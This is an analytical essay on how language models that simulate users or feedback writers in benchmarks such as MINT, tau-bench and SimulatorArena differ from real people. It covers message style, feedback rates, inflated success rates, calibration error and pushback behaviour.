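The tasks are 440 faulty programs that people had submitted to a programming contest site. Le and colleagues also ran two models without hints but with the same number of attempts. MINT's comparison with people lacked this control. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repaired 53.2% of the programs on its first try, 78.6% after further tries without hints, and 95.5% with hints. So 25 of the 42 percentage points it gained would have come from trying again. For Qwen3 Coder 30B, the figures were 35.9%, 57.7% and 90.9%, and most of the gain came from the hints.

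Using different levels of hint also lets evaluators measure how much help a model needs. This measure may be easier to apply to real users than a single feedback gain, since someone who can only describe symptoms could look for a model that does well with first-level hints. But the hints come from a language model that can see the correct program, and a real user's description of a symptom may be vaguer or wrong.

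### Recorded comments

Live feedback costs money for every new model, so *ConvCodeWorld* has a static version that uses recorded conversations in which GPT-4o commented on code by CodeLLaMA 7B, a weak model. Each new model receives CodeLLaMA's code with GPT-4o's comment and has to improve the code. The rank correlation between the static and live versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, depending on the setting and the measure.

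That is remarkably high, given that the evaluated models were repairing mistakes they hadn't made. It suggests that a benchmark can rank models in mostly the same order without a live exchange. The order of the top models is less reliable. With test results and expert feedback, GPT-4 scored 92.5% in the live version, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo at 88.5% and GPT-4o at 86.2%. The order was reversed in the static version, though only 1.6 points separated the three.

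GPT-4o wrote the comments in both versions, so the correlation shows only that models rank in much the same order with its recorded comments as with its live ones. It isn't evidence that the simulation is realistic.

### Good feedback that models fail to use

A low feedback gain can also be due to the evaluated model. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the feedback as good as possible and see what errors remained. A model had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained what had gone wrong. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

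Better feedback raised scores. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with these explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by fully using the feedback. On the AIME, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% short of that level.

Jiang and colleagues then used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the dataset and the version, o4-mini labeled 62.8% to 100% of them as cases where the feedback was clear and correct but Claude failed to apply it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The highest percentages are probably based on few problems, since Claude solved most of the questions in some datasets.

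On multiple-choice questions, the models often repeated one or two answers they had already been told were wrong, even though ten attempts were enough to try every option. Jiang and colleagues found no explanation in overconfidence, familiarity with the subject or the length of the reasoning required. Making the models discard answers they had already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

The programming benchmarks provide similar evidence. In one *ConvCodeWorld* test, the feedback was the correct code itself. GPT-4 then solved 97.9% of the problems, but the newer GPT-4o solved only 79.7%. *When Benchmarks Talk* attributes drops in performance to models using feedback badly rather than ignoring it. The models it tested also often improved after feedback that was wrong about whether their code worked. When the feedback was a sentence or a paragraph long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved equally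 often whether the verdict was right or wrong, perhaps because the rest of the feedback still contained useful details about the problem.

Newer models may have less of this trouble, at least in programming. In PAIR-Bench, DeepSeek V3.2 eventually repaired 99.3% of the programs, though it could get very explicit hints if needed.

### A gain belongs to a pair

It is therefore misleading to speak of a model's feedback gain as if it were a property of that model. One could write it as

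$$\Delta_{\text{feedback}}(m, w) = SR_5(m \mid w) - SR_5(m),$$

where $m$ is the evaluated model and $w$ the feedback writer, including what the writer knows and when it comments. In MINT, the gain ranged from −14.0 to +15.2 points when $m$ was GPT-3.5 and only the writer changed. When the writer was GPT-4 and only the evaluated model changed, it ranged from −0.7 to +17.2. A published gain needs both names attached, and probably the prompt as well.

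Real users are also values of $w$, and they vary widely, from experts who read the code to beginners who paste in an error message. None of these experiments includes real users, so we can't tell from them which simulated setting comes closest. *ConvCodeWorld* acknowledges that GPT-4o may miss some nuances of human feedback, but defends its use by citing MINT's comparison with human-written comments, which is based on those 113 comments.

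It also reports its own small check, in which two evaluators rated comments by the simulated expert and messages by real ChatGPT users. They found 55% of the simulated comments helpful and 25% similar to a human expert's. For the real messages, the figures were 35% and 30%. Like the annotators' verdicts in MINT, these ratings don't measure how many problems a model would solve with a real user's comments.

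## What happens to scores when people replace the simulated user

In MINT's comparison with people, a person supplied one comment and GPT-3.5 then continued alone. In later experiments, people played the user for whole conversations, so they could also respond to what the model did with their messages. The model looked more successful with most simulated users than with people, and some simulated users gave a wrong picture of which tasks were hard. In a separate experiment, though, models ranked much the same with simulated users as with people.

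### A customer instead of a tutor

*τ-bench* (read "tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent can look up and change records in a database and must follow a written company policy. The simulated customer is gpt-4-0613, the same version of GPT-4 that plays MINT's tutor.

The customer has instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent mentioned the required facts,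 in this case two amounts of money. Only one outcome is correct under the instructions, so every task has a ground truth, as in MINT.

MINT's GPT-4 advises the agent, whereas this customer has a goal. She can't see what the agent does in the database and wouldn't know how to do its job. Her feedback consists of answers, confirmations and objections, which is probably closer to what most users write. She can also cause a failure herself. In one conversation, the simulated customer didn't check the features of a lamp the agent recommended before accepting it. Yao and colleagues list such lapses as a limitation, but add that real customers also vary in skill and that agents have to cope with them. Real customers do vary, but they may not make the same mistakes, or make them as often.

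### Shorter messages and fewer thanks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. GPT-4 was not among the 31, but its successor GPT-4o was, and it wrote very differently from people:

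| Share of the customer's turns that… | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| contain a polite expression | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| have three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| change approach or ask for something else | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The person wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person twice answered "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

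Zhou and colleagues counted most of these features with crude word lists and search patterns. For example, "instead" counts as a change of approach. They also counted over all turns, so the figures don't show how customers react to a particular mistake. People and GPT-4o differ most in message length, which can be measured without interpreting the words.

The difference was even larger in planning tasks. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups wanted help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a new skill. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of their conversations. People gave no feedback on the assistant's answers in 71.7% of theirs, only positive feedback in 25.1%, and some negative feedback in 3.3%. The simulated users promised to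 follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people.

GPT-4o classified the feedback, and human checkers agreed with 98% of its labels in a sample. The people had more varied tasks than the simulated users and talked with models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only with GPT models. These mismatches seem unlikely to explain a difference this large.

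In MINT, GPT-4 comments on every turn. Most people in these planning tasks made their next request without commenting on the last answer, and the assistant had to work out from the request whether that answer had been good. If people in mathematics and programming behave at all like them, the amount of feedback in MINT is as unusual as its quality.

### An easier customer to serve

When people played the user, the agent completed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks. It did better when most of the general-purpose language models played the user, and its highest score with one of them was 77.8%. These percentages are consistent with 315 and 385 successes in 495 conversations each. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, although picking the highest of 31 results exaggerates it a little.

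Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent because they volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never really lose patience. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it, as it could have by varying only how much the customer reveals at first. A lower success rate also doesn't by itself show that a simulated user is realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or characters than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

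The success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check, and the people who had held the conversations often disagreed with it. They thought the task had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check (127 of 180, if the counts above are right). They also judged a third of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. It isn't obvious who was right, because a customer may not notice that the agent has exchanged the wrong lamp, but later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and checks.

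Simulated users are also too generous when they rate the service. GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, rated conversations that the people in them had also rated. Its ratings were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. Wang, Geng and colleagues asked their simulated users to rate the assistant on three qualities from 0 to 2. The averages were 1.91 to 2.00, compared with 1.57 to 1.66 for people. Ratings that are nearly all at the top of the scale can't be used to distinguish a good assistant from a mediocre one.

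### An index of realism, and a prompt that lowered it

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in an index from 0 to 100. For each feature of behaviour, they compare the simulated user's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

Equal values for the simulated user and real people score 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for polite turns, since $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \approx 0.48$, and about 7 for very short ones. Zhou and colleagues average these scores within four kinds of behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, how the customer seeks clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. The index is the average of six scores: the four behaviour averages, a score for matching people's success rates, and a score for matching their ratings.

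DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with a score of 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others, so none of the simulators came close to matching real people. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. More capable models tended to be more realistic only in the GPT series.

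Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulated user behave more like a person by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns (%) | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Customer's words that come in the first two turns (%) | 32 | 43 | 38 |
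| Uncertain turns (%) | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Turns with emotional language (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Turns with a long dash (%) | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-5-mini became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty and used less emotional language than before, even though the prompt asked for frustration. The calibration error, which measures how far success rates with simulated users are from those with people, rose from 18 to 29 points. So a simulated user can become more human in the most noticeable ways while success rates with it move further from those with people. This test used one prompt and one small model, so it doesn't show that prompting can't work.

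### Nearly right on average, wrong on particular tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that simulated the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark, and its training data may have included the tasks.) This range of almost nine points is wider than the gap between the three best agents in Yao and colleagues' original results, which were less than five points apart on the shop tasks. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which model simulated the customer.

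People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose these, Seshadri and colleagues ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks in which the agent never succeeded, three in which it succeeded once, and so on up to three in which it succeeded every time. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, which is 4.8 points lower. This rate can't be compared directly with the 67.0% to 75.9% above, because the 18 tasks were harder than the full set.

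This small difference hides larger ones at the separate levels of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues calculate the calibration error as

$$\sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The two largest gaps for US participants were at the 0% and 60% levels. On the three tasks that had never succeeded with the simulated customer, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the conversations with people. On those that had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded in 39.0%. If the two levels have equal weight, the average gap is

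$$\frac{|30.8 - 0| + |39.0 - 60|}{2} = \frac{30.8 + 21.0}{2} = 25.9 \text{ points}.$$

The simulation made the hardest tasks look impossible and moderately difficult ones look easier than they were. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points. With the signs kept, the average would be 4.9 points, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel.

### How much of the gap comes from the sorting

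Part of this error may come from sorting the tasks by only five runs each, which give a rough estimate of the agent's success rate on any one task. An agent that succeeds one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Some tasks at the 0% level are probably of this kind, and the agent would have completed them occasionally in further runs with GPT-4o as the customer. This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. The comparison then attributes to people a difference that would also have appeared in a second set of simulated runs.

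One can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that, before any runs, all success rates between 0% and 100% are equally likely. After $k$ successes in five runs, the expected success rate in further runs is then

$$\frac{k + 1}{7},$$

which is 14.3% for tasks that never succeeded and 57.1% for those that succeeded three times. Measured from these values, the gaps are 16.5 and 18.1 points, and their average falls from 25.9 to 17.3. On this assumption, about a third of the gap at these two levels comes from the sorting. Nearly all of that third is at the 0% level. At the 60% level, regression to the mean accounts for only about 3 of the 21 points, so people really do seem to have found those tasks harder. But with only three tasks per level, a single odd task could be responsible.

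Seshadri and colleagues also ran the 18 tasks again with a prompt that told the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different level. They take this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. Under the assumption above, however, we would expect about 11 of the 18 to move even with the same prompt, which suggests that the levels themselves are unstable. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task at least 40 times when they wanted reliable success rates for single tasks.

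Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they sort tasks by the average success rate across all their simulators. In their experiment, GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, while one group of people compared with the others had an error of 8.1 points. Even groups of people have an error above zero because gaps in either direction count as positive, so random variation doesn't cancel out. By this measure, GPT-4o was hardly worse than a second group of people would have been.

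The calibration error also limits how far GPT-4o can have inflated the success rate, because the error is at least as large as the difference between the overall rates. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent can have completed at most about 73% of the tasks, so the 77.8% must have come from a simulator with a larger error. GPT-5.1, for example, had an error of 17.2 points, although it ranks above GPT-4o on the overall index. The calibration error is therefore a better guide than the overall index to whether a simulator's success rates are trustworthy.

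### One simulated customer, different groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues used self-reports to divide the US participants into White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively.

The way the tasks were sorted can't explain the difference in success, because the groups of people being compared worked from the same pool of tasks. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but the 33.4% comes from only 22 people.

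The calibration errors partly reflect the differences in success rate. Since the simulated success rate is 50%, a group with a rate of 39.4% must have an error of at least 10.6 points. The Standard American English group's overall success rate almost exactly matches the simulated one, but its error is still 11.7 points because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others.

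It isn't clear why the agent was less successful with the second group. On average, the two groups' messages were about equally long and polite. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right product for the wrong version (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group). Seshadri and colleagues selected participants by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates were between 43.5% and 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

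A single simulated customer produces one success rate, which can't be right for both groups. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a name and a city from a particular country. This lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants. They re-sorted the tasks after changing the prompt, so chance may account for part of each change.

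### Rankings that mostly hold

Neither τ-bench experiment can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine models, either to get help with a mathematics problem or to write a document such as an email or a blog post. In the mathematics task, the evaluated model was the tutor and the user was the student, the reverse of MINT. The workers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user and, in a separate step, rated the resulting conversations.

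When GPT-4o played the student with an ordinary prompt, it wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then gave it a profile of a particular person, which could include how long that person's messages were, how they reacted to the assistant's suggestions, and what they knew or wanted. With the profiles that worked best for tutoring, GPT-4o wrote 24 words per message.

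To compare rankings, Dou and colleagues averaged each of the nine models' ratings separately for three difficulty levels in tutoring and three document types in writing, which gave 27 averages per task. The profiles raised the rank correlation between simulated and human results from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. Simulating the student as well as the rater therefore reduced agreement with the human results only a little further, while simulating the writer reduced it more. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents and a human one $5.33.

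There are two reasons to be careful with these correlations. GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations that served as the human standard, so each simulated user had a description of the person it was supposed to match. Also, someone testing a simulator on a new task would have to record conversations with real people first to get such descriptions.

The other reason applies to document writing, where people gave all the models similar ratings except for two small ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 series. Those two account for 6 of the 27 averages. If people clearly rated them lowest, a simulator that also put them last and ordered the rest at random would reach a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation without profiles was 0.55, which is hardly better, but the 0.70 with profiles suggests some ability to tell the other models apart.

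### How the order can be right when the scores are wrong

Dou and colleagues' results are compatible with those from τ-bench, because a simulator can inflate every score by about the same amount without changing the ranking. Dou and colleagues also adjusted the human ratings for how generous each person was, which removes most of the information about how high the ratings were. A correct ranking is enough for a laboratory choosing between agents, but inflated scores would badly mislead an airline that wants to know how many callers will still need a human clerk.

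Simulated users rank agents incorrectly when some agents benefit more than others from an easy customer. An agent that rarely asks questions will do well with GPT-4o, which supplies most details without being asked, and less well with people who answer in three words. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold.

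MINT's feedback gain is the difference between a model's success rate with GPT-4's comments and its success rate without them. If GPT-4's comments help more than people's would, the gain overstates the benefit of human feedback by that difference. For example, GPT-4's comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.2 points. If people's comments had raised it by only 8 points, MINT's estimate would be almost twice as high as it should be, even if the ranking of the 20 models stayed the same.

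### The people were playing a part too

The human results in the τ-bench experiments come from paid participants who acted out written instructions. They had no real purchase to return and lost nothing if the agent made a mistake. Real customers may be angrier, more persistent, or quicker to give up.

Role-playing also creates failures that real customers wouldn't have. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer. They held the user responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulated customer. A participant who overlooks a line in the instructions fails the task, because the final state of the database doesn't match the expected one. Real customers have no instructions to misread, usually know what they want, and can change their minds without making an error. Agents might therefore succeed more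 often with real customers than with participants, and the simulated success rates may be less inflated than they seem.

The selection of conversations may have had the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the part well enough and filled in the survey thoughtfully. In a trial with 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. Screening is reasonable when participants are paid and some will rush, but it also removes the kind of careless, confused or uncooperative people that a real shop has as customers.

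The participants in SimulatorArena had more freedom. They picked a mathematics problem that interested them, and those who wrote documents could choose their own topic. Even so, when two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, one reached the correct answer and the other didn't in 12 of 34 pairs.

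## What records of real conversations show that simulators leave out

In records of ordinary chatbot use, people wanted something for themselves, unlike paid participants, and no researcher had asked them for feedback. Much of the evidence comes from two public collections. WildChat holds conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free if they agreed to share their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots.

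### What people write back

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations. The table lists their five feedback categories with the nearest equivalent of each in MINT.

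| What the user does | Cases | Nearest equivalent in MINT |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 37 | None |
| Asks for clarification or a missing detail | 24 | None |
| Says what is wrong or how to fix it | 18 | GPT-4's comments |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 13 | The lazy user |
| Praises or thanks the model | 9 | GPT-4's "This is GOOD" |

In 50 of the 101 cases, the user either repeated the request or said only that the answer was wrong, so the model had to find the error itself. Only 18 comments resemble those GPT-4 writes after every turn as MINT's tutor. Rewording the request was the most common response, and in *When Benchmarks Talk* it was the form of feedback that helped models least.

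A user who doesn't comment on an answer may be satisfied, or may have ignored a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out an older category for users who ignore an error and carry on, because applying it requires knowing that the answer was wrong. They cite a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 in which other researchers had marked the errors. The sample contained 48 errors and only 11 pieces of feedback, so most errors drew no comment.

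Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on how it is defined. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of the 74 second messages did, although the sample consisted of conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found to contain feedback.

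Liu, Zhang and Choi count any sign that an answer fell short as feedback, including a request to label the y-axis of a plot, which someone else might call the next step in the task. This broad definition may explain why these rates look incompatible with those from the planning tasks, where 71.7% of conversations contained no feedback on the assistant's answers.

Praise is rare in both studies, and it doesn't always mean that an answer was good. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

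### Feedback that only one user could give

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' later study with planted errors also used complaints and corrections from real conversations. Before testing whether models could use these comments, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash remove any that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards said it should be vegan. Gemini kept 47.9% of the comments. A human annotator agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

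So roughly half of these comments were about what one particular person wanted. As MINT's tutor, GPT-4 could not have written the vegan comment, however well it understood cooking, because the recipe contained no mistake to point out.

The comments that Gemini kept helped models resolve users' complaints. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of them without seeing the comment and 89% with it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 26% and 53%. This evidence is weaker than that from the planted errors because the judge, another language model, checked whether a revision did what the comment asked, which favours a model that has read the comment. The judge also agreed with human annotators only slightly more often than chance. Still, real comments appear to contain information that even a strong model can't supply for itself, although they are shorter and vaguer than a tutor's.

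### Replaying a real conversation

The most direct way to compare a simulator with real users is to replay recorded conversations. A researcher cuts a conversation off after one of the assistant's replies, has the simulator write the user's next message, and compares it with what the person wrote. Both messages follow the same history, so a different topic or a better assistant can't explain the difference between them. But the simulator never continues from its own messages, so this method misses errors that build up over several turns.

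In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine open models the first two turns of WildChat conversations and had them write the third, which is the user's second message, using dozens of prompts. The models could also end the conversation, but they continued it 87.1% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the model. They did worse than random guessing at predicting which users would stop, because the score depends on finding the conversations that ended, and a simulator that almost never stops misses nearly all of them.

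The simulators most closely matched users who already wrote like a language model, with a first message that was long, polite and free of typos. They were also better at continuing a story than a technical conversation, so they may be less accurate at simulating users in programming.

Ivey and colleagues gave 12 people the same task. The participants' messages resembled the real user's no more closely than the simulators' did in vocabulary, meaning or style, though the participants did better on sentence structure and on predicting who would stop. A person reading someone else's conversation doesn't know what that user had in mind, so it isn't fair to criticize a simulator for failing to reproduce the exact message. A fairer test is whether the simulator produces each kind of response about as often as people do over many conversations.

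A classifier can pool small differences over thousands of messages. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) replayed technical-support chats from a telecommunications company with GPT-4o-mini as the customer. They trained a small language model to tell GPT-4o-mini's messages from the real customers', and it was right 92.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then had another model translate all the messages into polite English to remove differences in tone. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was still right 86.6% of the time, so tone can't be the whole difference.

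When GPT-4o-mini acted as judge, it scored its own messages higher for coherence than the real customers' messages (4.87 against 4.30). A researcher who chose a simulator using such a judge would pick the one whose messages the classifier could most easily identify as simulated.

### Less friction, more detail

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, compared WildChat users with four simulators that differed in their prompts. These are the percentages of conversations in which the user showed each kind of behaviour:

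| Behaviour | People | Prompted simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Refines the request step by step | 48.4 | 17.8–19.5 |
| Corrects an error | 17.0 | 11.8–14.1 |
| Complains | 4.1 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Pushes back | 2.1 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Is playful | 7.0 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Writes in great detail | 11.5 | 28.4–41.2 |

The largest gap is in step-by-step refinement. People often ask for something, look at the result and adjust the request, whereas the simulators tended to state everything in detail. Three of the four simulators held longer conversations than people did, which gave them more opportunities to refine, so length can't explain the gap.

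In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) also compared whole conversations. They collected about 1,000 from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 domains such as nutrition, job applications and songwriting. For each one, they gave seven simulators a one-sentence summary of the user's task and had each simulator start a new conversation with GPT-4o-mini. They compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language complexity, personal information, knowledge, and grammar and spelling errors.

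For the categories of feedback, the comparison uses the total variation distance,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of real messages in category $i$ and $q_i$ the share of simulated ones. GPT-4o-mini as the user had a distance of about 45%, which means that almost half of its messages would have to move to another category to match people's. Most of the prompted simulators gave much more praise than people. They also volunteered more about their supposed families, pasts and plans.

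The simulators' prompt described people as lazy users who make typing errors and don't give all the information at once. With the plainest version of the prompt, GPT-5.2 made errors at about the human rate, but it wrote 659 words per conversation, compared with 150 for people, and its feedback differed from theirs by 27.5%. In job applications, GPT-4o-mini mostly asked how to improve a résumé, whereas real users told the chatbot to write or edit one. A benchmark with this simulator would test whether a model gives good career advice, even though most people want a document.

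Some of the simulated users' extra praise may be deserved, because they all talked with GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked with a variety of mostly older chatbots, including some weak ones. A replay would have ruled out this explanation. The labels, which also came from a language model, are least certain for open criticism, because the conversations used to check them contained very little of it.

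### Averages, gaps and reactions

A simulator can give a type of response at the wrong rate, for example by complaining in 2% of conversations when people complain in 4%. An evaluator who knows both rates can partly correct for this by giving the conversations with complaints more weight. Weighting can't correct for a type of response the simulator never gives, because no simulated conversations contain it. In the replay experiment described next, 6 to 10% of real users changed the subject and the simulators never did, probably because of their prompt.

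A simulator can also give each kind of response as often as people do, but at the wrong times. If people and the simulator both complain in 4% of conversations, but the simulator complains as often after good answers as after bad ones, its overall rate will match theirs, yet it will not complain less about a better assistant. Finding this fault requires measuring how the complaint rate changes with the assistant's behavior.

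### Challenges and endorsements

Xindi Huang measures such a change in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*. Huang searched WildChat for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or explicitly endorsed a position the user had stated as their own, then had a simulator write the user's next message. The main simulator was Luna, an OpenAI model from the GPT-6 series. The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements to which both the real user and Luna replied.

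Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna did so after 27.1% of each. Huang defines the stance gap as

$$D = \big[P_{\text{sim}}(\text{pushback} \mid C) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{pushback} \mid E)\big] - \big[P_{\text{real}}(\text{pushback} \mid C) - P_{\text{real}}(\text{pushback} \mid E)\big],$$

where $C$ stands for a challenge and $E$ for an endorsement. For Luna, this gives $(27.1 - 27.1) - (20.5 - 8.2) = -12.3$ points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to −8. A simulator that pushed back ten points too often in both situations would have a gap of zero, because the excess cancels out. The gap therefore measures only the reaction to being contradicted, and says nothing about the average.

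Other simulators have different faults:

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge (%) | Pushback after an endorsement (%) | Stance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 | +8 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 react to a challenge about as strongly as people do, or slightly more so, but push back more than twice as often overall. Huang tested the three Claude models on only 200 conversations each, too few to tell Haiku apart from either Luna or real users. Still, the table shows that simulated users are not always too agreeable, since four of these five push back more than people. The prompted simulators of Tennenholtz and colleagues pushed back less than people, but in conversations that Huang's search for clear disagreements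 and agreements would mostly have missed.

### A fact-checker in the user's place

Luna does respond to something in the assistant's reply. Huang had a language model judge whether the position that the assistant took was correct, and split the pushback rates accordingly:

| Assistant's reply | Real users (%) | Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8 | 48.8 |
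| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real users mainly object to being contradicted, while Luna mainly objects to errors, especially errors in its own favour. In one conversation, the user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross the horizon, and the real user repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, rejected the claim it was supposed to hold, replying that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system and that the argument failed.

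Luna pushed back at the same rate, 27.1%, after challenges and endorsements, but this is partly a coincidence. It pushed back about 5 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement when the assistant was right, and about 9 points less often when the assistant was wrong. The published rates imply that the assistant was wrong in roughly a fifth of the challenges and a quarter of the endorsements, and in that mix the two differences cancel out. In a sample with more false claims, Luna would have pushed back more often after endorsements.

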